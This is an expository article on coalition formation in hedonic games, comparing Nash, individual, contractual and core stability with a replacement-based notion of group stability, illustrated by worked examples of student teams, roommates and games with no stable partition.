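# Group stability in team formation: when no team would gain by replacing a member

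## Partitions, preferences over teammates, and four kinds of stability

Coalition formation is the part of game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions) that deals with how people sort themselves into groups. Students form project teams, researchers form labs, and parties form governments. Economists and computer scientists in this field mostly want to know which divisions into groups will last. They call a division stable when nobody who could change it wants to.

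That leaves open which moves people can make, such as whether a student can join any group she likes and whether the group can turn her away. Different answers give different kinds of stability. A division is group stable when no team can replace one member with an outsider so that the outsider and all the remaining members gain. Several older notions use the same simple model and differ only in the moves they allow.

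### The model

Six students, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli and Fay, have to split into groups for a class project. A coalition is any non-empty set of them. A partition, or coalition structure, divides all six into coalitions, with each student in exactly one. One partition is {Ana, Ben, Dev}, {Chloe, Eli}, {Fay}, where Fay, working alone, is a coalition of one. A team is one of the groups in a partition, usually of a fixed size. A partition is usually written π, and π(i) is the coalition that contains player i, so here π(Fay) = {Fay}.

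A hedonic game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a ranking of all the coalitions that player could belong to. Ana ranks only the groups that include her and has no preference about how the other students divide themselves up. Aziz and Savani (2016) point out in *Hedonic games* that such preferences ignore every dependence between coalitions. The model would not fit, for example, if the teacher graded on a curve, so that Ana's mark fell whenever a rival group was strong.

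Each player ranks whole groups and need not have a fixed opinion of each teammate. Suppose Ana writes well but cannot program, while Ben and Dev can both program. Ana expects a mark of 50 alone, 70 with Ben, 70 with Dev, and 72 with both. Adding Dev raises her expected mark by 20 if she is alone, but by only 2 if Ben is already on the team. No single number describes Dev's value to Ana, because her utility (a number for how good an outcome is for a player) depends on the whole team.

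We can still write Ana's utility as a sum if we include sub-teams as well as individuals. Suksompong (2018) proves in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* that this works for every hedonic game. Values are assigned from the smallest groups to the largest, and each group gets whatever value its sub-groups don't already account for. Being alone contributes 50 to Ana's utility, and the pairs with Ben and Dev contribute 20 each, for a total of 90. Her utility for the trio is 72, so the trio itself contributes −18, which is the overlap between two programmers. If only individuals and pairs contribute, preferences are additively separable and each teammate has a fixed worth.

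If Ana has never worked with Ben, a number like 70 is often an average. Say Ana thinks there is a 75% chance that Ben is a strong programmer, which would mean a mark of 76, and a 25% chance that he is a weak one, which would mean 52. Her expected utility from the team {Ana, Ben} is then 0.75 × 76 + 0.25 × 52 = 70. In general, Uᵢ(t) denotes the average payoff that player i expects from team t, given what i knows about the members' abilities. Averaging requires utilities whose sizes are meaningful, whereas a plain hedonic game requires only that each player can rank teams from better to worse. Once each player has computed the averages, the averages give a ranking of the teams, so the result is a hedonic game. Two players with different information may rank the same team differently.

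Players in this model cannot bargain over money, so Ana cannot pay Ben to join her. Endriss (2020), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, places hedonic games among the simplest games in which players lack a common currency and so cannot necessarily split what a coalition earns. Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, describes them slightly differently, as what a more general game becomes when everyone knows in advance how each coalition would divide its total payoff. Under that description, a hedonic game can involve money, as long as players cannot negotiate their shares.

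The idea goes back to Drèze and Greenberg's *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), where a player's utility depended on both the goods the player consumed and the coalition the player belonged to. They called the dependence on the coalition the "hedonic aspect" and introduced two notions of individual stability. The version without consumption goods came two decades later, in Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez's *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (2001) and Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). Most later work uses Bogomolnaia and Jackson's definitions of stability against moves by a single player.

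### Who may move, and whose consent they need

Karakaya suggests comparing stability notions by who can deviate from the partition and what the deviators have a right to do. A deviation is a change of groups that the players making it prefer to the current partition. In a hedonic game, what deviators have a right to do depends mostly on whose consent they need to move.

A ≻ᵢ B means player i strictly prefers coalition A to coalition B, and A ≿ᵢ B means i finds A at least as good as B. H is either a group in the partition π or the empty set ∅, and a player who "joins the empty set" goes off alone. A player consents to a move if it leaves them better off or indifferent.

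Start with a single player who may move without anyone's permission. A partition is Nash stable if no player would rather join another existing group, or be alone, whatever that group thinks of it:

π(i) ≿ᵢ H ∪ {i}, for every player i and every H in π ∪ {∅}.

Karakaya's example is a citizen of one EU country who moves to another. Neither country has a veto.

Research teams do not work like that. A researcher can usually quit one without permission, but cannot join another unless its members agree. This is the rule behind individual stability: no player can gain by joining another group, or being alone, without making a member of the new group worse off. In notation, for every i and H,

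if H ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i), then H ≻ⱼ H ∪ {i} for some j in H.

Leaving may need permission too. Karakaya mentions criminal organisations, which have reasons to control both who comes in and who gets out. A partition is contractually individually stable if every move that a player wants would hurt someone in the new group or someone in the old one:

if H ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i), then H ≻ⱼ H ∪ {i} for some j in H, or π(i) ≻ₖ π(i) \ {i} for some k ≠ i in π(i).

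The fourth combination is free entry with restricted exit, as in an army that takes any healthy volunteer but does not let him leave. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, call the corresponding form of stability contractual Nash stability. It gets much less attention than the other three.

Now let several players move together. They leave their present groups, without permission from those they abandon, and form a new coalition of their own. A coalition T blocks a partition if every member of T would be strictly better off in T. A partition is core stable, or "in the core", if no coalition blocks it:

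there is no coalition T with T ≻ᵢ π(i) for all i in T.

The strict core is the same idea with a lower bar for deviating. It is enough that one member of T gains and no member loses:

there is no coalition T with T ≿ᵢ π(i) for all i in T and T ≻ⱼ π(j) for some j in T.

The definition of the core does not mention consent, but its conditions on T require consent, since everyone in T must want the new coalition or, in the strict version, at least not mind it. Karakaya shows an exact link to the notions for single players. Suppose any set of players may move at once, including into existing groups, under the research-team rule (leave freely, enter only where the members do not object). Then the partitions that survive every such move are exactly those in the strict core. Here a move counts if at least one mover gains and none loses.

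### Which notion implies which

Among the single-player notions, Nash stability implies individual stability, which implies contractual individual stability, because each step gives more people a veto and so removes some of the moves that could upset the partition.

Strict core stability implies core stability because a coalition whose members all gain is also one in which someone gains and nobody loses. It also implies individual stability. If player i would gain by joining a group H, and nobody in H would lose, then H ∪ {i} is a coalition in which someone gains and nobody loses, so the partition is not in the strict core.

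A partition in the ordinary core may not be individually stable. For example, player 2 may prefer working with player 1 to working alone, while player 1 is indifferent. The partition in which both work alone is in the core, because player 1 would not strictly gain from forming the pair {1, 2}. But it is not individually stable, or even contractually individually stable, because player 2 would gain by joining player 1 and nobody would be worse off.

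This gap comes entirely from indifference. If no player is ever indifferent between two different coalitions, then any new coalition that makes none of its members worse off makes all of them better off. The core and the strict core are then the same, and every partition in the core is individually stable.

Neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. Suppose three students face a project that needs all of them, and a pair would do a lot of work for nothing. Each student ranks the trio first, being alone second and a pair last. If all three are alone, none of them wants to join just one other, so the partition is Nash stable. But it is not in the core, because the three would block it by forming the trio, which they all prefer. The game worked out below has a core partition that is not Nash stable.

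Sung and Dimitrov also define weak individual stability, which both the core and individual stability imply. A partition is weakly individually stable if no player can join another group, or go off alone, so that the player and every member of the receiving group strictly gain. A single indifferent member of that group can therefore block the move. In games with many ties, allowing indifferent players to block a move can determine whether a stable partition exists.

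Coralio Ballester proved in 2004 that every hedonic game has at least one contractually individually stable partition. For each of the other four main notions, some games have no partition that satisfies it. If a partition is not contractually individually stable, some player can gain by a move that hurts nobody, and repeating such moves must eventually lead to a stable partition. With n players, each player can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions and never becomes worse off, so each can improve at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times. The process therefore stops after at most n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) moves, which is nine for three players. Sung and Dimitrov extend the argument to a somewhat stronger notion.

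### The undesired guest

Bogomolnaia and Jackson have a three-player example with the name "an undesired guest". Players 1 and 2 like each other and dislike player 3, who would like to join them. These rankings, from best to worst, fit the story:

- Player 1: {1,2} ≻ {1} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3}
- Player 2: {1,2} ≻ {2} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {2,3}
- Player 3: {1,2,3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {3}

Players 1 and 2 would each rather be alone than on a team with player 3, but if player 3 is on their team, each prefers that the other be on it too. Player 3 prefers any company to being alone. Three players can form five different partitions. The rankings have no ties, so the core and the strict core coincide and need only one column.

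| Partition | Core and strict core | Nash stable | Individually stable | Contractually individually stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | no | no | no | no |
| {1,2}, {3} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {1,3}, {2} | no | no | no | yes |
| {1}, {2,3} | no | no | no | yes |
| {1,2,3} | no | no | no | yes |

If everyone is alone, players 1 and 2 both want to pair up, so the coalition {1,2} blocks the partition. Player 1 also gains by joining player 2, who welcomes the move, and nobody is left in the old group to object, so the partition fails every test.

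In {1,2}, {3}, players 1 and 2 have their favourite coalition, so neither can strictly gain by joining a blocking coalition. Player 3 is already alone and cannot block alone either, so the partition is in the core. It is not Nash stable, because player 3 prefers {1,2,3} to being alone and would join players 1 and 2. It is individually stable, because players 1 and 2 would both lose if player 3 joined, and either one's objection is enough to prevent it. Both notions are needed because whether this partition lasts depends on whether a player can join a coalition without its members' consent.

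In {1,3}, {2}, player 1 is with the guest, player 3, but would rather be alone and would most like to be with player 2. Player 1 can go off alone without hurting anyone in the new group, since it has no other members, so the partition is neither Nash stable nor individually stable. The coalitions {1} and {1,2} both block it. But if player 3 must agree to player 1's departure, player 1 cannot leave, because player 3 would end up alone. Player 3 cannot leave either, because the only move player 3 would like is to join player 2, who would refuse. The same reasoning applies to {1}, {2,3} with players 1 and 2 exchanged.

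When all three are together, players 1 and 2 would each rather be alone, which rules out the core, Nash stability and individual stability. The partition is still contractually individually stable, because each of them would veto the other's exit. If player 1 left, player 2 would be alone with the guest, which is player 2's worst outcome, and the same holds for player 1 if player 2 left.

Four of the five partitions pass the contractual test, including one in which two of the three players would rather be alone. The test guarantees that some partition always passes, but the trade-off is that it admits partitions like that one. By contrast, no partition of this game is Nash stable, and following the moves shows why. From {1,2}, {3}, player 3 joins the pair. Player 1 then leaves, which gives {1}, {2,3}. Player 2 then leaves player 3 and joins player 1, which restores the original partition.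 If player 3 foresaw this, they might not join the pair. But all of these notions are myopic, in Sung and Dimitrov's term: players compare their present coalition with the one they would be in straight after the move, and do not consider what the others will do next.

Small changes in the rankings can shift all this. Sung and Dimitrov analyse a game with the same player 1, but with a player 2 who likes the guest:

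- Player 1: {1,2} ≻ {1} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3}
- Player 2: {1,2,3} ≻ {1,2} ∼ {2,3} ≻ {2}
- Player 3: {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3} ∼ {2,3} ≻ {3}

The sign ∼ marks indifference. The partition {1,2}, {3} is again in the core and individually stable but not Nash stable. Player 2 would now welcome player 3, but player 1 still objects, and one objection is enough to block the move. The partition {1}, {2,3} is also in the core, and it is Nash stable as well, because player 1 would rather be alone than join the other two, and neither of them can do strictly better by moving.

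The strict core, however, is empty in this game. Player 2 is indifferent between players 1 and 3 as partners, which under the strict core is enough to block both {1,2}, {3} and {1}, {2,3}. In the first partition, player 2 could join player 3, who would gain while player 2 lost nothing. In the second, player 2 could return to player 1, who would gain in the same way.

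## What group stability requires, and how it differs from individual stability and the core

When the guest in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's example joins players 1 and 2, their pair becomes a trio. A player who moves alone usually shrinks the old group and enlarges the new one. Many teams cannot change size, though. A teacher may require project teams of exactly three, and a tennis doubles pair cannot add a third player. An outsider can then join only by replacing a member.

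Hssaine and Banerjee (2018), in *Information Signal Design for Incentivizing Team Formation*, study an organiser, such as a course instructor, who knows more about the participants' abilities than they do and can influence which teams form by choosing what to tell them. For teams of two, the paper uses the standard notion of a stable matching. For larger teams, all of the same size *a*, Hssaine and Banerjee use what they call group stability, which requires that no team would gain by replacing a member.

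### The definition, clause by clause

Suppose everyone is in a team of size a. The partition is group stable if there are no two teams t and t′, with a player i in t and a player j in t′, for which both of these conditions hold:

Uⱼ(t ∪ {j} \ {i}) > Uⱼ(t′)

Uₖ(t ∪ {j} \ {i}) > Uₖ(t), for every k in t other than i.

As before, U is the average payoff that a player expects from a team, and t ∪ {j} \ {i} is team t after j replaces i. The upper condition means that j expects more from the changed team than from j's current team. The lower condition means that every remaining member of t expects more from the changed team than from t. The partition is unstable if at least one choice of t, t′, i and j meets both conditions.

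The six students from the class project form two teams of three, and everyone on a team gets the same mark. Ana, Ben and Chloe expect 60, and Dev, Eli and Fay expect 65. If {Ana, Ben, Dev} would expect 75, the partition is not group stable, because Dev would gain 10 marks by taking Chloe's place, and Ana and Ben would gain 15 each. If {Ana, Ben, Dev} would expect only 63, Ana and Ben would still gain from the replacement, but Dev would lose 2 marks, so he would not move. When teammates share a mark, everyone on the new team gains exactly when its mark is higher than both old teams' marks.

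Chloe has no say in being replaced, and neither do Eli and Fay, who lose Dev. If the teacher insists on teams of three, Chloe would presumably join Eli and Fay, but the definition sets no condition on what happens to them. Suppose {Chloe, Eli, Fay} would expect 45. Chloe then loses 15 marks, and Eli and Fay lose 20 each. The partition still counts as unstable, even though the three students who agree to the change gain 40 marks in total and the other three lose 55.

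Ana and Ben can replace Chloe without the power to expel her, because they can leave together and start a new team with Dev. This requires only the right to leave. Members of a blocking coalition have the same right, since they also leave their old teammates without asking them.

The remaining members must agree to a replacement, and each agrees only if they expect to gain from it. If Ben expected exactly as much from a team with Dev as from one with Chloe, the replacement would fail. Under individual stability, members who are indifferent to a newcomer can't block the move. Among the ten notions that Sung and Dimitrov classify, the closest is weak individual stability, which also requires every member of the receiving group to gain. Under that notion, though, the newcomer joins without replacing anyone.

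Everyone who must agree to a replacement judges it by their own estimate, based on the information they have. Hssaine and Banerjee count anything the organiser has announced as part of that information. Publishing test scores can therefore make a group stable partition unstable without changing anyone's ability.

The definition does not cover moves in which someone leaves to work alone, or in which a team drops a member without a substitute, takes on an extra member, or replaces two members at once. If Chloe could earn a mark of 70 by working alone, her team, with its mark of 60, could still be part of a group stable partition. This is reasonable in Hssaine and Banerjee's setting, because the participants have to divide into teams of a given size. A teacher who accepts solo projects would also want to require that nobody prefers working alone to their present team.

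Group stability is myopic, like the older notions, so it doesn't matter that Eli and Fay might later tempt Ben away from his new team.

### Where the definition comes from, and a clash of names

Hssaine and Banerjee attribute the definition of group stability to Bogomolnaia and Jackson's 2002 paper. Suksompong instead takes Nash stability, individual stability and contractual individual stability from that paper, and *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) credits it with formalising the first two for hedonic games. None of these three definitions involves a newcomer replacing a member.

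General lists of stability concepts don't contain the replacement rule either. The survey *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) gives the core, the strict core and the three single-player notions as examples. Sung and Dimitrov's classification is longer, but its deviations either involve one player joining or leaving, or allow any new coalition to form. The link between the replacement rule and the 2002 paper therefore depends on Hssaine and Banerjee's citation, and the wording of the definition is theirs. They may have meant to cite the standard reference for stability when people have preferences over whole teams, but this is a guess.

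The term "group stability" is also ambiguous. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, and Suksompong both use "individual and group stability" in their titles, where group stability means stability against deviations by groups, which is the core. This can mislead readers who apply a result from one paper to another. For example, Brandl and colleagues construct a game with 40 players, each of whom counts every other player as a friend or not, in which every partition has a blocking coalition. Some partition of those players may still be group stable in Hssaine and Banerjee's sense, because their condition is easier to meet.

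### Why every core stable partition is group stable

Suppose a partition is not group stable. Then some player j can take the place of some player i in a team t, in such a way that j and all the remaining members gain. Call the changed team T, so that

T = t ∪ {j} \ {i}.

Player j strictly prefers T to their present team, t′, and everyone else in T strictly prefers T to their present team, t. Every member of T would therefore be strictly better off in T, so T blocks the partition. Since every partition that is not group stable is blocked in this way, every core stable partition is group stable. Partitions in the strict core are group stable too, because they are also in the core. In the class project, the blocking coalition is {Ana, Ben, Dev}.

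The proof also shows that a replacement is a blocking coalition of size a in which a − 1 members are already on the same team. Conversely, any such coalition is a replacement, in which j, the member from elsewhere, replaces i, the missing teammate. So a partition into teams of size a is group stable exactly when it has no blocking coalition of this kind.

Between group stability and the full core lies the core restricted to size a, which contains every partition that no coalition of exactly a players blocks. The full core also rules out blocking coalitions of every other size, including single players who would rather be alone. Every partition in the full core is in the restricted core, and every partition in the restricted core is group stable.

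Group stability is weaker than the core because it considers only new teams formed by replacing one member of an existing team. With n players in teams of a, each of the n/a teams has a members who could leave and n − a outsiders who could join, so there are n(n − a) possible replacements. For 30 students in teams of three, that is 810. These students can form 4,060 trios, of which ten are existing teams and 4,050 are new. A replacement can produce 20% of the new trios. The other 80% have members from three different teams, and group stability doesn't rule out a deviation by any of them. With 12 students in teams of four, replacements cover 96 of the 492 possible new teams, which is also about 20%.

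### Teams of two, and two teams of three

For teams of two, nothing is lost. Let t be the pair {i, k} and t′ the pair {j, l}. If j takes i's place, the new team is {j, k}, and the two conditions become

Uⱼ({j, k}) > Uⱼ({j, l}) and Uₖ({j, k}) > Uₖ({i, k}).

In words, j and k are not partners, and each prefers the other to their present partner. Any two people from different pairs can be j and k, because j would replace k's present partner. So a partition into pairs is group stable exactly when no two people each prefer the other to their present partner. This is the usual "no blocking pair" condition, which Hssaine and Banerjee use for two-person teams and trace back to David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on marriages and college admissions. Group stability generalises it to larger teams.

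The argument relies on the fact that a new pair always consists of one person from an existing pair and one from elsewhere, so a − 1 of its members are automatically on the same team. The same thing happens with two teams of three, because any new trio drawn from the six students must have two members from one team and one from the other. For example, {Ana, Dev, Eli} is Dev, Eli and Fay's team with Ana in place of Fay. All 18 possible new trios are therefore replacements, so a partition of six students into two trios is group stable exactly when it is in the core restricted to trios.

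With two teams of four, a partition can be group stable without being in the core. Let the teams be {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, each worth 1 to every member. Let {1,2,5,6} be worth 2 to every member and all other teams of four be worth 0. Replacing one member always produces a team with three players from one team and one from the other, which is worth 0, so the partition is group stable. It is not in the core, because players 1, 2, 5 and 6 would all gain by forming their own team. This can happen whenever teams have four or more members, because a new team can then take two members from one team and the rest from another, which requires replacing at least two members of either team.

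With three or more teams of three, a new trio can have one member from each of three teams, and group stability does not rule out such a trio either. So when there is more than one team and more than one person on each, group stability is guaranteed to match the restricted core only for pairs, with any number of players, and for two teams of three.

### Nine players in three teams

The smallest example with trios needs nine players, in the teams {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Only teams of three can form, and everyone on a team gets the same payoff. Each of the three existing teams is worth 1. One trio with a member from each team, {1,4,7}, is worth 2, and every other trio is worth 0. Nine players can form 84 trios:

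| Kind of trio | How many | Worth to each member |
|---|---|---|
| The three existing teams | 3 | 1 |
| Two players from one team and one from another | 54 | 0 |
| {1,4,7} | 1 | 2 |
| Other trios with one player from each team | 26 | 0 |

Every replacement leads to one of the 54 trios with two players from the same team. The newcomer and both remaining members would each go from 1 to 0, so nobody wants the change and the partition is group stable. It is not in the core, because players 1, 4 and 7 would each go from 1 to 2 by forming a team.

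Players 1, 4 and 7 could not form a team through a series of replacements that their new teammates would agree to. Turning {1,2,3} into {1,4,7} requires replacing both 2 and 3. If player 4 replaces player 2, the new team {1,3,4} is worth 0 to each member. Players 1 and 4 might accept this if they expected player 7 to replace player 3 next, but the definition does not allow for such planning, and player 3 would have good reason to refuse.

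If players 1, 4 and 7 leave to form the better team, the other six can only form trios worth 0. The total payoff then falls from 9 (nine players with 1 each) to 6 (three players with 2 each). Every partition into trios that no other trio would block has this lower total. The trio {1,4,7} blocks any partition that doesn't include it, since no other trio is worth 2 to anyone. Partitions that include it are safe, since those three players already have their best outcome and the other valuable trios each need one of them. There are ten such partitions, one for each way to divide the other six players into trios. So in this game the partition with the highest total payoff is group stable but is not in the core restricted to trios.

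Whether group stability or the core is more realistic depends on who can make plans with whom. Ana and Ben already work together, so they need to talk to only one person to recruit Dev. Players 1, 4 and 7 are on three different teams, and each has to leave two teammates at the same moment. In a large online course, where students may hardly know anyone outside their own team, agreements across three teams could be much rarer than agreements like Ana and Ben's with Dev, which is an argument for group stability.

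The argument is weaker when the teams have not formed yet. On the first day of a course, nobody has teammates to leave, and it is hard to see why {1,2,4} could get together and {1,4,7} could not. Hssaine and Banerjee mainly study how teams form, but they adopt the definition without discussing why a team should be able to change only one member at a time. If a partition is meant to predict what people will do when they can all talk freely, a blocking coalition like {1,4,7} seriously undermines that prediction.

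### Group stability and individual stability

Neither group stability nor individual stability implies the other. A partition can be group stable without being individually stable when teams would benefit from growing. Suppose four players are in two pairs, {1,2} and {3,4}, and each member gets 1 in any pair and 10 in any trio. Any replacement, such as player 3 taking player 2's place, produces another pair worth 1 to each member, so nobody gains and the partition is group stable.

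The partition is not individually stable, because player 3 can join players 1 and 2, and all three then go from 1 to 10. Since everyone in the new group strictly gains, the partition also fails weak individual stability. It is not in the core either, because {1,2,3} blocks it. No pair blocks it, so checking only pairs would miss the one change that anyone wants.

An example in the other direction has four people with estimated abilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. As in Hssaine and Banerjee, a person either is highly able or isn't, and each number is the probability that they are. Both partners in a pair receive a payoff equal to the expected number of highly able people in it, which is the sum of their two numbers. Being alone, or in a group of three or four, is worth nothing. If the 0.9 person pairs with the 0.3 person and the 0.8 person pairs with the 0.4 person, everyone's payoff is 1.2.

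No single player can gain by moving, since anyone who leaves a pair ends up either alone or in a trio, and both are worth nothing. The partition is therefore Nash stable, meaning that no player would want to move even if nobody could object, and so it is also individually stable. But it is not group stable, because if the 0.8 person replaces the 0.3 person, the new pair expects 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and both its members gain 0.5.

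The people with abilities of 0.4 and 0.3 lose from this. If they form a pair, they expect 0.7 each instead of 1.2. The 0.3 person would veto the change if allowed, but the definition gives the displaced member no veto, and in this example that is the only reason the pairing does not last.

Four people can form pairs in three ways, and the verdicts are:

| Pairs | Expected payoffs per person | Individually stable | Group stable |
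|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with 0.8, and 0.4 with 0.3 | 1.7 and 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 with 0.4, and 0.8 with 0.3 | 1.3 and 1.1 | yes | no |
| 0.9 with 0.3, and 0.8 with 0.4 | 1.2 and 1.2 | yes | no |

If only teams of the required size are worth anything, individual stability does not narrow down the possibilities, whatever the team size or number of players. A player who moves alone either makes another team too big or ends up without a team, gets nothing, and so would rather stay. Every partition into full teams is therefore Nash stable, however badly the players have chosen their teammates. When team sizes are fixed, a useful notion of stability has to let at least two people act together, and replacement is a modest way to do this.

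A partition can be both group stable and individually stable without being in the core. The nine-player game provides an example if players get 0 whenever they are alone or in a group of any size other than three. The partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} is still group stable. It is also Nash stable, and therefore individually stable, because any single player who moved would go from 1 to 0. But {1,4,7} still blocks it, which requires three players to move at once and form a team with one member from each existing team.

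A partition in the full core is both group stable and individually stable, except that it may fail individual stability when some players are indifferent between coalitions.

### Partitions with teams of different sizes

The formula for group stability applies to any partition, including ones whose teams differ in size, but a partition can be group stable even when players would gain by leaving their teams. In the undesired-guest game, players 1 and 2 would each rather be alone than on a team with player 3. The partition with all three together is still group stable, because there is no outsider to replace anyone. The partition in which all three are alone is also group stable, because if player 2 replaces player 1 in the team {1}, player 2 is still alone. Yet players 1 and 2 would both gain by forming a pair.

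In every hedonic game, whatever the players' preferences, the partition with everyone in one group and the partition with everyone alone are both group stable. So if teams can be of any size, a group stable partition always exists and is trivial to find. Whether one exists is an interesting question only if the team size is fixed strictly between one and the total number of players.

A fractional hedonic game from Brandl and colleagues shows what else the formula misses when sizes vary. In such a game, a player's utility for a coalition is the average value the player gives its members, counting the player's own value as 0. This game has four players, and the two players in each pair value each other equally. Players 2 and 3 value each other at 3. Player 1 and one of those two, say player 2, value each other at −2. Every other pair has a value of 1.

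In the partition {1}, {2,3,4}, player 4 gets (1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 that player 4 would get with player 1. Player 1 would get (−2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0 by joining the others, which is no better than being alone. Players 2 and 3 get 4/3 each and have no better group to join, so the partition is Nash stable.

It is also group stable. Player 1 would lose by replacing player 3 or player 4, because the new team would include player 2 and the average would be negative. Player 1 would like to replace player 2, but player 3 would then drop from 4/3 to 2/3. Players 2, 3 and 4 do not want to take player 1's place and be alone.

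But as a pair, players 2 and 3 would each get 3/2 instead of 4/3, so {2,3} blocks the partition. They would drop player 4 and take nobody in return. Player 4 cannot stop them, and neither individual stability nor group stability covers this move.

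## Four small games with no stable partition

In some games every partition is unstable, meaning that however the players divide themselves up, somebody wants to move and can. To prove this for a particular game, one has to find such a move for each partition. This is quick when there are few players, because two players can form only two partitions, three can form five, and even five can form only 52.

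### One player wants company and the other solitude

Two players are enough to rule out Nash stability. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, describe a standard example with the nickname "run-and-chase". Alice would rather be alone than with Bob, and Bob would rather be with Alice than alone:

- Alice: {Alice} ≻ {Alice, Bob}
- Bob: {Alice, Bob} ≻ {Bob}

If the two are apart, Bob joins Alice. If they are together, Alice leaves. There are no other partitions, so none is Nash stable.

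No partition is Nash stable because Bob wants to be with Alice, she doesn't want to be with him, and Nash stability lets either of them move without the other's consent. Requiring consent for either joining or leaving gives a stable partition. If Bob needs Alice's permission to join her, they stay apart, and that partition is individually stable and in the core. If Alice needs Bob's permission to leave him, they stay together.

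The undesired guest is a larger version of the same game, in which player 3 chases two players. It might seem that the problem would go away if everyone agreed on which coalitions are better. Suksompong has a counterexample, in which three players all use this one list:

{1,2} ≻ {1} ≻ {2} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {3}

Being alone is player 3's worst outcome, so player 3 always wants to join somebody when alone. When player 3 shares a coalition with player 1, player 2 or both, at least one of them would rather be alone. So no partition is Nash stable, even though the players never disagree about how two coalitions compare.

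### Three players who prefer pairs

The core survives one-sided liking, because every member of a blocking coalition has to want it. It fails in a three-player game from *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*:

- Player 1: {1,2} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {1} ≻ {1,2,3}
- Player 2: {2,3} ≻ {1,2} ≻ {2} ≻ {1,2,3}
- Player 3: {1,3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {3} ≻ {1,2,3}

Every player would rather be in a pair than alone, and would rather be alone than in the trio. Player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1.

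| Partition | A coalition that blocks it | Why its members gain |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | {1} | Player 1 prefers being alone to the trio |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2} | Both prefer a pair to being alone |
| {1,2}, {3} | {2,3} | Player 2 prefers player 3 to player 1, and player 3 was alone |
| {2,3}, {1} | {1,3} | Player 3 prefers player 1 to player 2, and player 1 was alone |
| {1,3}, {2} | {1,2} | Player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3, and player 2 was alone |

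The last three rows form a loop. The pair {1,2} is replaced by {2,3}, then by {1,3}, then by {1,2} again. Every game without a stable partition has such a loop. Each partition leads to another, and there are only finitely many, so the players must eventually return to one they have left.

The players' favourites form a cycle, and changing one player's preferences breaks it. If player 3 preferred player 2 to player 1, players 2 and 3 would be each other's first choice, and the partition {2,3}, {1} would be in the core.

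Individual stability fails in this game too. Player 2 can change the partition {1,2}, {3} into {2,3}, {1} by leaving player 1 and joining player 3, who prefers having player 2 as a partner to being alone. Player 1 loses a partner but can't prevent the move.

Each partition into a pair and a single player fails group stability, because the single player can take somebody's place in the pair. But the partitions with everyone together and with everyone alone are group stable, as they are in every hedonic game. A game can therefore lack a group stable partition only if the team size is fixed.

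### Four roommates

Suppose four students must share two double rooms. Gale and Shapley used a case like this in their 1962 paper to show that a stable pairing may not exist. The students rank each other as follows:

- Student 1: 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- Student 2: 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4
- Student 3: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4
- Student 4: any order

There are three ways to pair them, and each has a blocking pair.

| Rooms | Blocking pair | Why both gain |
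|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | {2,3} | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to 4 |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | {1,3} | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to 4 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | {1,2} | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to 4 |

We can also see this without the table. Whoever lives with student 4 would rather live with either of the other two students. Each of students 1, 2 and 3 is the first choice of another of the three, so one of the two students in the other room ranks student 4's roommate first. Those two would both gain by moving in together. Student 4's own ranking doesn't matter, because nobody would leave a room to live with student 4.

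For teams of two, a partition is group stable exactly when it has no blocking pair, so this game has no group stable partition. Starting with students 1 and 2 in one room and students 3 and 4 in the other, student 3 takes student 1's place beside student 2, leaving students 1 and 4 to share the other room. Student 1 then takes student 2's place beside student 3. Finally, student 2 takes student 3's place beside student 1, which restores the original partition.

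All three pairings are still individually stable if a room for one or three is worth nothing to anybody.

The other three students are happy to escape being paired with student 4, just as the players in the three-player game were happy to escape being alone. Their preferences among themselves form the same cycle of three. Gale and Shapley proved in the same paper that a stable matching always exists in a marriage market, where men rank only women and women rank only men. Any cycle of favourites there alternates between men and women, so it has an even number of members and can be split into couples in which every second person has their first choice.

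### Five players at a round table

The three-player game requires players who like each of two partners but hate having both. Additively separable preferences rule this out, because a player who values two teammates positively must value the two together more than either alone. A game with these preferences and no stable partition must therefore produce its cycle in another way.

*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* describes a five-player game with no stable partition. The players sit in numerical order at a round table, with player 2 to the right of player 1 and player 1 to the right of player 5. Each player values the neighbour on the right at 1, the neighbour on the left at 2, and the other two players at −4. Being alone is worth 0.

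A player's two neighbours together are worth only 3, so anyone in a group with a non-neighbour has a negative total and would rather be alone. This rules out 41 of the 52 partitions. The other 11 consist only of single players and pairs of neighbours, and because five is odd, at least one player is alone. Take any player who is alone, say player 1. Player 2, on the right, now gets at most 1, from player 3, and would get 2 from player 1. Player 1 would go from 0 to 1, so both gain when player 2 joins player 1.

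| Kind of partition | How many | Move that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody shares a group with a non-neighbour | 41 | That player leaves to be alone |
| Two pairs of neighbours, one player alone | 5 | The player to the right of the lone player joins them |
| One pair of neighbours, three players alone | 5 | The player to the right of a lone player joins them |
| Everyone alone | 1 | Any player joins the neighbour on the left |

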